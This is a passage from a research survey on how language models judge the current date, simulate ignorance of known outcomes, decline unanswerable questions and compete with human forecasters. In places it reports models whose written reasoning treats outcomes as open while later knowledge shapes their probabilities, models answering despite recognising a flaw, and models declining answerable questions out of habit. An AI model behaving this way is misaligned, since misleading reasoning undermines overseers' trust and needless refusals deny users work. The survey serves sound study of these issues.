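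But the direction also responds to numbers that only look like years. In the early layers, an activation from the sum "999 - 1 + 1789 is" changed the tense more than 90% of the time. This effect faded in later layers, where the direction apparently becomes more specific to dates.

The researchers found no such mechanism for the declared year. They switched off parts of the model to see which ones mattered. The important places changed with the wording of the question and often included the first word, even when it had nothing to do with time.

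### Telling a model that it is another year

Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo2 1B with a system prompt giving the year as 2023, then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model correctly stated the year in the prompt for 94.6% of the 351 years tested. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt for only six (1.7%) and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

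They also tried fine-tuning on data with shifted years, and weight editing, which changes a small part of a model's parameters directly. These are the results for eight targets, with the declared year first and the tense-based year second:

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit aimed at declared year | Edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
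| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

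Each weight edit moved the year it targeted and left the other year almost unchanged. Applying both edits to the same model would be an obvious next step, but the researchers did not test this.

Shifted fine-tuning moved the switch between tenses forward by up to about 30 years but hardly backward at all. Even the forward shifts are less impressive than they look, because those models probably used the wrong tense for many other years. The researchers scored how well the verbs matched the target across all the years from 1900 to 2250, with lower scores being better. A model that always split its probability evenly between the tenses would score about 0.69, while the models fine-tuned towards 2029, 2041 and 2058 scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52.

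The 1.7% figure is also a limited guide to ordinary use, because almost nobody needs a model to write as if it were 1900 or 2250. In practice, the date is more likely to be a few years after the cutoff. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the tense switched at 2029, but when the prompt gave 2041, it switched at 2024. One success so close to the cutoff isn't enough to tell whether models would do well in ordinary use.

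Results for newer models are mixed. With only a system prompt, Qwen3.5 27B stated the right year every time, and its tense matched that year for 53.3% of targets. Qwen3.5 9B also stated the right year every time, but its tense matched for only 1.1%. Gemma 3 4B followed the prompt more often in its tense (39.9%) than in the year it stated (23.1%). These figures count only exact matches, so a model whose tense always switched one year too early would score zero. All three models are much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

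### What the tense shows about belief

On its own, a model's preference for "will" after "In 2025 there" is evidence only of what its training text was like, not that the model believes 2025 hasn't happened yet. Van Adrichem and colleagues got similar results without a language model, by counting how often each verb follows "In [year] there" in OLMo2's training data. The current year implied by the counts was 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second. For the two OLMo2 models, it was 2021 and 2022 after the first stage, and 2023 and 2024 after the second.

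The swapping experiment goes further by showing that information the model extracts from the year controls the verb. This information could be as simple as "this number looks like a past year".

A better test of belief would be whether the model uses the same date when answering other questions, and OLMo2 mostly doesn't. The researchers asked about 18 things that change over time, such as who had most recently won the Nobel Peace Prize, wording each question three ways. The fine-tuned models, which gave the year as 2023, answered correctly for that year only 25% of the time. They declined to answer 54% of the time, and most of their other answers were out of date.

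The tense a model favours also depends on the opening phrase. OLMo2 favoured the past tense after "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to the 2028 Games. It did the same for all 29 events in that test, whether or not they had happened. The most likely reason is that English writers mostly use "During the..., there" to report things that are over, so this result is not good evidence that the model treats the 2028 Olympics as a past event.

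The tense preference has a more basic limit when it comes to separating settled claims from open ones. The direction in OLMo2 can only help a model place events before or after the present. "In 2027 there will be a total solar eclipse" and "In 2027 there will be a recession" have the same year and verb, so the direction could work perfectly and still carry no information about which claim is settled.

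### Events after the cutoff

A model's mistake about the current date matters most for events between its training cutoff and today, which have already happened but are still in the future in its training text. If a model trained up to June 2026 writes in December that the August eclipse "will cross northern Spain", the tense is wrong but the date and place are right. If it writes that Burgos "may have cloud", the mistake is worse, because it presents a settled fact as an open one.

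Models sometimes respond as if the current date were earlier than it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a post by Simon Willison, who asked Google's Nano Banana about events in December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. They also cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in November 2025 that a model rejected the claim that the year was 2025 and treated it as a trick.

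Giving the date in the system prompt should help a model answer a direct question about the year. It may not change the verb tenses in the rest of the answer, so a model could state today's date correctly and then describe last summer's eclipse as upcoming. The experiments raise this possibility but don't demonstrate it, because they measured only one word after a short opening. A chatbot writing a full answer has room to work out that an August eclipse is already past in December.

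A date in the system prompt can also have side effects. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), some dates made Llama models refuse ordinary test questions and lose accuracy. Llama's standard prompt prints a cutoff of December 2023 just above today's date, and changing the cutoff line changed how much accuracy the models lost. Four other model families also had a cutoff line next to the date, but none lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy.

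*LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. Models may also state a cutoff earlier than their real one while inventing events from well after their training ended.

Even so, a model's probabilities can change abruptly at the cutoff. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), researchers asked a model to recall whether an outcome for a company on a given date was up or down, or to answer "unknown". They added the probabilities of "up" and "down" to measure how far the model acted as if it knew the outcome. For share prices, this total reached an average of about 0.88 in 2020. In a second application, it was below 0.00001 for all 6,619 queries about dates after the cutoff. But it was above 0.5 for only 2.1% of the queries about earlier dates, so a low total doesn't mean that an outcome came after the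 cutoff, because the model may never have learned an earlier one.

### Treating a known outcome as open

A model may also have to do the reverse and treat something it knows has happened as undecided. Researchers want this so that they can test forecasting on past events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had been resolved before every model's cutoff, and about 275 after every model's cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They reasoned that if the models could really set aside later knowledge, their Brier scores should be about the same for both groups of questions.

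The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events like elections is harder to suppress.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because someone who truly knew nothing after January 2023 would also find 2025 harder to predict than 2023. Part of the remaining gap might therefore appear even if a model pretended perfectly. A second comparison avoids this problem. On questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had probably seen the outcomes in training, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training ended that September, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2 had no such advantage on questions that were new to both models. Knowing the outcomes therefore seems to explain much of the gap, and it would inflate any forecasting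 score based on questions whose outcomes a model had already seen.

The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. When they reasoned step by step under the instruction, over 98% of their reasoning contained no explicit reference to anything after January 2023. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, suggested a starting point of 10–20%, and answered 4%. A careful person in early 2023 might have said the same, so a single answer like this doesn't prove that the model used later knowledge. Taken together, though, the models' probabilities were more accurate than they could have been without later knowledge, even though their reasoning presented the outcomes as open.

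The three models trained specifically for reasoning had cleaner reasoning but a larger remaining gap, 0.086 compared with 0.064 for the other six. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, propose checking each claim in a forecast's stated reasons and removing anything from after the cutoff. That should catch later information that appears in the reasons, but it might miss knowledge that affects the forecast without being stated.

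Pretending to know less also works better when the question asks directly about what the model is supposed to ignore. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models to answer as if their training had ended earlier. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time when the question asked for the changed fact itself, such as who the US president is. When the answer had changed only as a consequence of a later event, they did so 19.2% of the time. For example, a model pretending that its training ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, since nobody then knew that a pandemic would delay them. Two reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, at 48–72%. These successes are compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because a model can change its answer and still let its knowledge affect a probability.

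Models do better when they are told to restate their pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether various historical events had ever occurred, with pretended cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. These instructions raised the share of correct "no" answers from 72% to 89.5%. But such figures depend heavily on the questions. With the same basic instruction in both tests, GPT-4o changed its answer to 14% of the indirect questions in Gao and colleagues' test and 57% in Asai and colleagues' filtered version.

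A model that says an event hasn't happened may still treat it as settled. Before an Olympics takes place, the right answer to "Has it happened?" is no, but the Games may be firmly scheduled. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) makes this distinction in its instructions for criticising a model's answers. An answer may describe an event after the cutoff as planned if people knew of the plan before the cutoff, but not as completed.

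Asking a model to pretend it doesn't know an outcome seems to work differently when the outcome is in the prompt instead of the training data. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) describes a test in which models estimated how likely an outcome of an everyday situation was, then were told it had happened and asked to ignore that and estimate again. People usually give higher estimates once they know the outcome (hindsight bias). GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower ones on average. The models may have overcorrected, and the small average change could hide larger errors in both directions.

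Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found errors of that kind. They asked two older models to make decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, as if they didn't know the applicant's race and gender. This instruction moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave when the prompt left out these details. When a model could consult a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the details, it could find out how it would actually answer without them.

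The only way to get such a copy for knowledge acquired in training is to train another model on older text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1700 to 1913. Their model assigned increasingly low probabilities to descriptions of events from around 1913 onwards, while a modern Llama model showed no such decline. The 1913 model still produced some correct information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the researchers traced to a later volume of a series that had begun before 1913.

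## What models do when the answer cannot be known in advance

The 1913 model's training text ends too early to cover the Civil Rights Act, but people can look the law up. No source can show who will win the 2028 election. A model asked about it can decline to answer, give a probability or name a candidate. Most research on this choice has tested whether models decline, using questions that are unanswerable for other reasons.

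### Questions without answers

In *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), Amayuelas and colleagues collected questions with no definite answer, which they called known unknowns, and sorted them into six groups: future events, unsolved problems, controversies, false premises, counterfactuals and ambiguous questions. About a fifth of the questions (659) were about the future, such as which share will perform best over the next ten years. To decide whether a model had declined to answer, the researchers measured how closely its response resembled stock phrases of uncertainty. This would catch "It's impossible to know" but could miss "A is slightly ahead, though two years is a long time".

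Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined most of these questions with 19 other datasets and tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions of six types. Here is an example of each type (those about Burgos, the voting age and jazz aren't from the benchmark):

| Type | Example | What would supply an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? | The dog's weight |
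| Unclear question | What is the voting age? | The name of the country |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Nothing, since leopards have no wings |
| Out-of-date knowledge | Was Burgos cloudy during the August eclipse? | A newer source |
| Opinion | Is jazz better than opera? | An agreed standard |
| Unknown answer | Which share will perform best over the next ten years? | Waiting ten years |

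Only the last type includes open claims, and it also includes unsolved problems in science. Of the benchmark's 30 question sets, counting subsets separately, 12 leave out a necessary detail and only one consists entirely of questions about the future. Even a test about dates may not involve the future. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) train models to decline questions such as who Anna Karina's husband was from 1966 to 1967. She had no husband then, because she had divorced in 1965.

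Noticing that a question leaves out the dog's weight is a different skill from noticing that an election is undecided. A model can ask for the dog's weight, but no follow-up question would help it identify which share will perform best over the next ten years.

The models were best at declining questions with unknown answers, which Kirichenko and colleagues describe as the exception to a general weakness. Most models declined nearly every question in a set of known unknowns that includes future events. They declined almost none of the medical questions that the researchers had made unanswerable by removing the patient's details. So even models from 2024 seem to have recognised many open outcomes when asked about them plainly.

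The benchmark defined declining broadly, though. A judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, counted an answer as declining if it expressed enough uncertainty or included enough caveats. An answer like "A has about a 55% chance, but it's far too early to say" would probably count. The judge's labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The judge's prompt also included whether the model should have declined, which may have influenced the verdict in doubtful cases.

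The benchmark's best-known finding is about reasoning models, which have extra training in working through problems step by step. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models their developers had started from:

| | Unanswerable questions declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 46% | 81% |
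| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 43% | 80% |

The rate of declining to answer fell by an average of 24 percentage points. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer about maths and science, it generally became more accurate but no better at declining, and sometimes worse. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, declined 66% of the time, so a low rate isn't inevitable. These averages cover all six types of question, and they don't establish that reasoning training makes a model more likely to name the winner of an election.

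### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Reasoning models sometimes express doubt while working on a question and then give a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this with maths problems that lack necessary information. One problem uses an operation, ⊗, without defining it. The researchers prompted five models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so for only 17–54% of the unsolvable problems in one dataset, and for 31–82% of those in a second dataset of word problems.

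The researchers also interrupted failed attempts at problems from the first dataset at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In over half of the attempts that had run out of space, the model said "I don't know" at least once. It could often explain what was wrong with the problem, although the request for an explanation already revealed that the problem was unanswerable. For most models, a simple classifier trained on their internal activity correctly classified problems as answerable or unanswerable more than 80% of the time by the end of their reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise the flaw but don't act on it.

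A model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether the question has an answer. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five small models by pairing answerable questions with unanswerable ones and checking how often different measures ranked the two correctly. Confidence measures ranked 54–67% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity ranked 97–99% correctly.

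However, a classifier that saw only the words of the questions was right for 87% of pairs, because many of the unanswerable questions were philosophical and were worded differently. Wagner therefore repeated the test with real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false premise. The classifier trained on internal activity fell to 69–73%, and the one that saw only words fell to 59%. The models' activity seems to carry some information about whether a question is answerable, but much less than the first result suggests.

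Neither study used open outcomes. If the same gap exists for such outcomes, a model could have the information that nobody can know a result yet and still predict it.

### The effect of offering a way out

Many tests let a model decline to answer by choosing an option such as "Unknown", but adding that option can change the result. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added it to true-or-false logic questions that all had correct answers. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding a random word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had almost the same effect. The extra option had little effect on most four-option questions.

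When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had avoided. Someone who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would probably do about as well, so "Unknown" may often have been a reasonable choice. But the models' explanation for choosing it was wrong. When asked whether the problem was with them or with the question, they chose the question 94.6–100% of the time.

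Models also differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer, and in one test these differences were far larger than the effect of removing the correct answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, the Claude models declined 36–49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically reliable for just two models.

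A model that often declines questions about the future may therefore be doing so only out of habit. To rule that out, an experiment must also include answerable questions, as the most relevant study of open outcomes does.

### Share prices with more and more data

Aggarwal, an independent researcher, asked twelve models whether a share's closing price would be higher in ten trading days. There were 40 cases, all dated after the models' training cutoffs. The prompt described the model as an assistant to an analyst with a client, and offered three choices:

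- give a "best directional probabilistic call"
- search the web, which could return nothing about events that hadn't happened yet
- decline, and tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable

Aggarwal varied how much data came with the question:

| Data in the prompt | Share of responses that gave an answer |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| The current price and the price ten trading days earlier | 14.8% |
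| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The full panel included measures of recent momentum, average prices, volatility and trading volume, and a label for the state of the market, such as "BEAR_VOLATILE". In a smaller experiment with 16 cryptocurrency events and seven models, the share of answers rose with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

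These results matter only if the panel doesn't help predict whether the price will rise. Aggarwal chose cases so that half the prices rose and half didn't, but a balanced set can still be predictable. A better reason to think the panel doesn't help is that if a handful of standard indicators reliably predicted the next ten days, traders would act on them and the price would move at once. A rise is therefore close to a coin flip for anyone who has only the panel, though perhaps not exactly one.

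### Real numbers and invented ones

In a separate experiment, Aggarwal tested whether the numbers on the panel had to be true. The same twelve models saw 24 events, each with four versions of the data:

| Version of the data | Share of responses that gave an answer |
|---|---|
| A smaller panel with real numbers | 24.5% |
| A full panel with real numbers | 37.6% |
| A full panel with six indicators taken from another date | 38.3% |
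| A full panel with every number taken from another date | 36.8% |

The false panels were internally consistent, so a model couldn't detect the substitution by checking the arithmetic. They increased answering about as much as the real panel did. The smaller panel still had the price, its seven-day change, a momentum indicator and the trading volume, although the paper sometimes describes it as no panel. The experiment therefore compares less data with more data, and its 24.5% isn't comparable with the 6.5% for a question on its own.

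Aggarwal concludes that the models respond to authoritative presentation and not to information. The models didn't need accurate data to start answering, but they had no way to tell that the numbers were false. A careful human analyst given a forged panel would also treat it like a real one, whether reasoning about the figures or just impressed by the layout. Two other results are better evidence of what the models were responding to. Answering rose with the number of indicators, which supports the idea that presentation matters. But it collapsed when the panel belonged to another asset, so the models were reading at least part of the content.

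### Which models changed their behaviour

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the shares of responses that gave an answer for seven of the twelve, in the experiment with invented panels and in another on cryptocurrency, sport and weather:

| Model | Smaller panel | Full real panel | Six false indicators | Crypto, sport and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 63% | 71% | 71% |
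| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 13% | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

In the experiment with invented panels, both OpenAI models and Gemma answered nearly every time. Those three models account for almost all of the 24.5% answer rate with the smaller panel. The three Claude models answered 1.4% of the time with the smaller panel and 40.3% with the full real one, which accounts for about three quarters of the overall rise. Four models were recorded as never answering, but one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, gave unreadable output 75% of the time, and this was counted as not answering.

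Aggarwal writes that one developer's models account for the effect. That is roughly true of those 24 events, but the last column is a reason not to generalise. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered none of the questions there, while Claude Opus 4.8, which had been fairly cautious, answered 86% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which never exceeded 17% in the other experiment, answered 49%. With so few events, we can't say which models have the problem in general. Size doesn't seem to prevent the problem, since GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered every unpredictable question in the last column.

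### Whether the models recognise an open outcome

The models could read the panels, and they didn't decline questions simply because a panel was included. Aggarwal tested this with 72 questions that the panels do answer, such as whether a momentum indicator is above 42.6. The models never declined one, and all but one of their 859 answers were correct.

But these questions only require finding a number and comparing it with another, and they are all about the present, so a model that declined every question containing "will" would get a perfect score.

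Aggarwal got a better test of recognition by telling the models to classify how knowable the outcome was before choosing what to do. With the full panel, they called it irreducible, meaning that no information could settle it in advance, 90% of the time. After calling an outcome irreducible, they almost never answered (4 times out of 910, including questions with no data). The instruction cut answering to 10.2% overall, so nearly all the remaining answers came from the tenth of cases that the models hadn't called irreducible.

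Aggarwal takes this to mean that the models can make the judgment but normally don't use it when deciding whether to answer. That fits what Liu and colleagues found in maths, and the models also did very well on a question about an explicitly fair coin. But the instruction may have supplied the idea of an irreducible outcome, and the models may simply have agreed. Ling and colleagues found that models readily blame the question even when it has an answer. Here, at least, the instruction did no measurable harm on the answerable questions, so the models weren't applying the label to everything. The experiment didn't test how often they would call an eclipse irreducible if the question came with a panel of astronomical data.

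In another experiment, six open-weight models estimated how much better than guessing they could do on each question. A cutoff on this estimate, chosen to give the best result, separated answerable questions from unpredictable ones with 83.7% accuracy. The models' own choices were correct 67.9% of the time, or 73.9% excluding searches. In 89% of the cases where they answered an unpredictable question, they had reported almost no advantage over guessing.

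### Is "52%" a failure?

Aggarwal treats any decision to answer as a commitment, so "52%" counts as a failure just as "95%" does. That rule produces the 54.0% failure rate, which drops to 7.5% if only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count as failures. The probabilities were on average only 7.7 points from 50%.

A probability near 50% is about the best forecast anyone can make for one share over ten days. The prompt also encouraged such answers by offering a "probabilistic call" as the first choice. "52%" gives a client about as much information as "nobody can predict this", so "commitment" seems too strong a word for most of these answers.

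The wording of the choices also matters. In pilot runs, the effect disappeared when the prompt included a note that 50 meant a coin flip or an option called "unknowable". Aggarwal left out such wording because it gave the models the safe answer. That is a fair reason, but slightly different wording could have produced a much lower figure than 54.0%. In ordinary conversation, a model can give a number and also admit that the outcome is open, as in "About 50%, and nothing on this panel changes that". AbstentionBench's judge would probably count that sentence as declining to answer, but Aggarwal's rule would count it as a commitment.

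The models' inconsistency is harder to defend. If 52% is a fair answer with a panel, it is just as fair without one, yet the models gave a probability for only 6.5% of the questions that came with no data. Answering more often with the panel would make sense if the panel improved their forecasts, but it apparently didn't. Their Brier score with the full panel was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always saying 50%. In pairs of one price that rose and one that didn't, the models gave the higher probability to the price that rose only 34.6% of the time.

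The scores are better evidence that the panel's forecasts were useless than that the models are reliably worse than a coin flip. The models agreed with each other within a case 90% of the time, so the 257 answers are closer to 40 separate tests, all from one period in the markets. If prices are coin flips, a forecaster who always says 42% or 58% should expect a Brier score of about 0.256. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the models' tendency to expect recent price movements to continue, which was wrong in that period but might have scored well in another.

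### Football and rain

Aggarwal repeated the experiment on three other subjects, with 24 questions each. One of the twelve models was different, and the fullest panels had fewer indicators than the one for shares. These are the shares of responses that gave an answer:

| Subject | No data | Two values | Fullest panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency prices in 30 days | 9.4% | 22.6% | 34.7% |
| The next match in a sport | 4.2% | 29.2% | 36.8% |
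| Rain in ten days | 9.1% | 5.6% | 55.7% |

The increase for cryptocurrency is the most useful check on the result for shares, because Aggarwal recorded what the prices did. Sport and weather have no recorded outcomes, so nobody can check whether those probabilities were any good. Sports results are open, but one team is often better than the other, which is why bookmakers can offer different odds on them. A model that gives no probability for a strong team against a weak one therefore leaves out useful information.

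Models have even less reason to decline to answer about rain, because forecasts have some skill at that range. The panel included a rain probability from an ensemble, a set of weather-model runs with slightly different starting conditions. A model that reads "24%" and answers "24%" is probably doing the right thing, but the scoring counts it as a failure. Aggarwal acknowledges this and treats the weather results as only suggestive. Weather showed the largest rise in answering of the three subjects, and it was the only one where the panel gave the models a good reason to answer.

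## How forecasts compare with what happened

Judging whether 24% was a good estimate of the chance of rain requires comparing many such forecasts with what happened, because a single wet day is compatible with both 24% and 90%. Several organisations now collect language models' forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. The best AI systems do about as well as the best human forecasters. But nearly all the questions are open ones, such as who will win an election, so the scores are much weaker evidence about how models handle settled ones, such as when an eclipse will occur.

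### Asking before anyone knows

A live benchmark asks models questions before the answers exist. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) did this for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Its program registered each match with its kickoff time and the rule for deciding the result. It asked seven models to forecast each match when its stage of the tournament opened, 24 hours before kickoff, and two hours before kickoff. It stored every reply with the time and the exact prompt, and gave a model one chance to repair a reply in the wrong format. Official results entered the database only after the forecasts.

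The order matters because models can't reliably ignore a result they have seen. Using questions from after the training cutoff helps, but a model that searches the web may still find the result. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a forecasting agent on past questions. (This is not the Murphy who split the Brier score in 1973.) The agent's searches had a date limit, a second model removed pages that revealed the outcome, the data tools stopped at the forecast date, and a filter blocked sites that would give the answer. An audit still flagged 1.5% of the search results that got through.

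A live test also has to hide other people's forecasts. Metaculus runs tournaments for AI bots and has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. It kept the professionals' answers private so the bots couldn't copy them. In the spring 2026 tournament, a new question opened for the bots every two hours and closed after 90 minutes.

### How overconfident models were in 2025

A year ago, the evidence suggested that leading models were badly overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five of them on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated cutoffs, and about 40% of the answers were "yes". Forecasting 40% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.240. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better, scoring 0.227, but the other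 four models did much worse, scoring between 0.339 and 0.433.

Part of this gap probably comes from a misunderstanding. The model had to answer yes or no, then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once, although most of the correct answers were "no" and it got 65% of the questions right. It was most likely reporting its confidence in its own answer. If so, "no" followed by 95 meant a 95% chance of "no", but the scoring counted it as a 95% chance of "yes".

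Nel's tables support this reading. In one, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 27.7% of the cases where its number was above 90, but in another, which treats every number as the chance of "yes", it was wrong in 66.3%. The tables differ in the same way for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. Even an error rate of 27.7% at over 90% confidence is serious overconfidence. But Nel's finding that extra reasoning made calibration worse isn't safe to rely on, because it depends largely on GPT-5.2's scores.

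Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have used the scale as intended:

| Stated chance of "yes" | Questions | Answer was "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 19% |
| 10–20% | 32 | 19% |
| 20–60% | 143 | 34% |
| 60–90% | 69 | 65% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 70% |

Events generally happened more often when the model gave them higher probabilities, but its most extreme forecasts added almost no information. Events it put below 10% happened as often as those it put at 10–20%, and events above 90% happened only slightly more often than those at 60–90%. The top row has 20 questions, so one or two different outcomes would change this pattern. The model's resolution, calculated from Nel's full table, is about 0.034. Perfect separation of the events that happened from those that didn't would have scored 0.24.

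### Level with the best people

ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better).

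By July 2026 that lead had disappeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which often concern one-off events and need more judgment. On an early leaderboard covering only the database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

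The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest here, but the institute also warns that the adjustment grows less reliable with time.

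Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Its head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ Pro team's probability for it)

A score of 0 means a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season so far. The last column translates it into a single example, the probability that bots would have given to an outcome the Pros put at 70%:

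| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

In the last two seasons, the team of ten Pros had a lead over the team of the ten best bots that was far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, compared with nine in the spring.

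Bots have beaten most human entrants in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that a system from the company Preseen came third in the spring. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen and describes these tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and a 16 September *Economist* article about the Metaculus Cup.

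Alexander writes that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as "If A wins, will the stock market crash?", than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Forecasts of AI progress are also weak. This summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics within the year. One surprise at 5% proves little, since about one in twenty such events should happen. But Alexander describes forecasts of AI progress as too low year after year, and repeated errors in the same direction suggest bad calibration.

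### The forecasting system and the chatbot

Most of the leading entries are not chatbots. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them into a final number. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a similar product from FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The answer took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. A chatbot does much less work on the same question.

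Metaculus runs 65 simpler bots, most of which use the same short prompt with different models. The best of them in the spring used GPT-5.1 and finished 18th of 173. The leaders' extra machinery isn't the only reason they did better, because their makers could switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus's bots stayed the same. The simple bot also does more than a plain model, since it searches the news and combines five forecasts. Alexander put ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems, and expected them to match top humans by the end of 2026.

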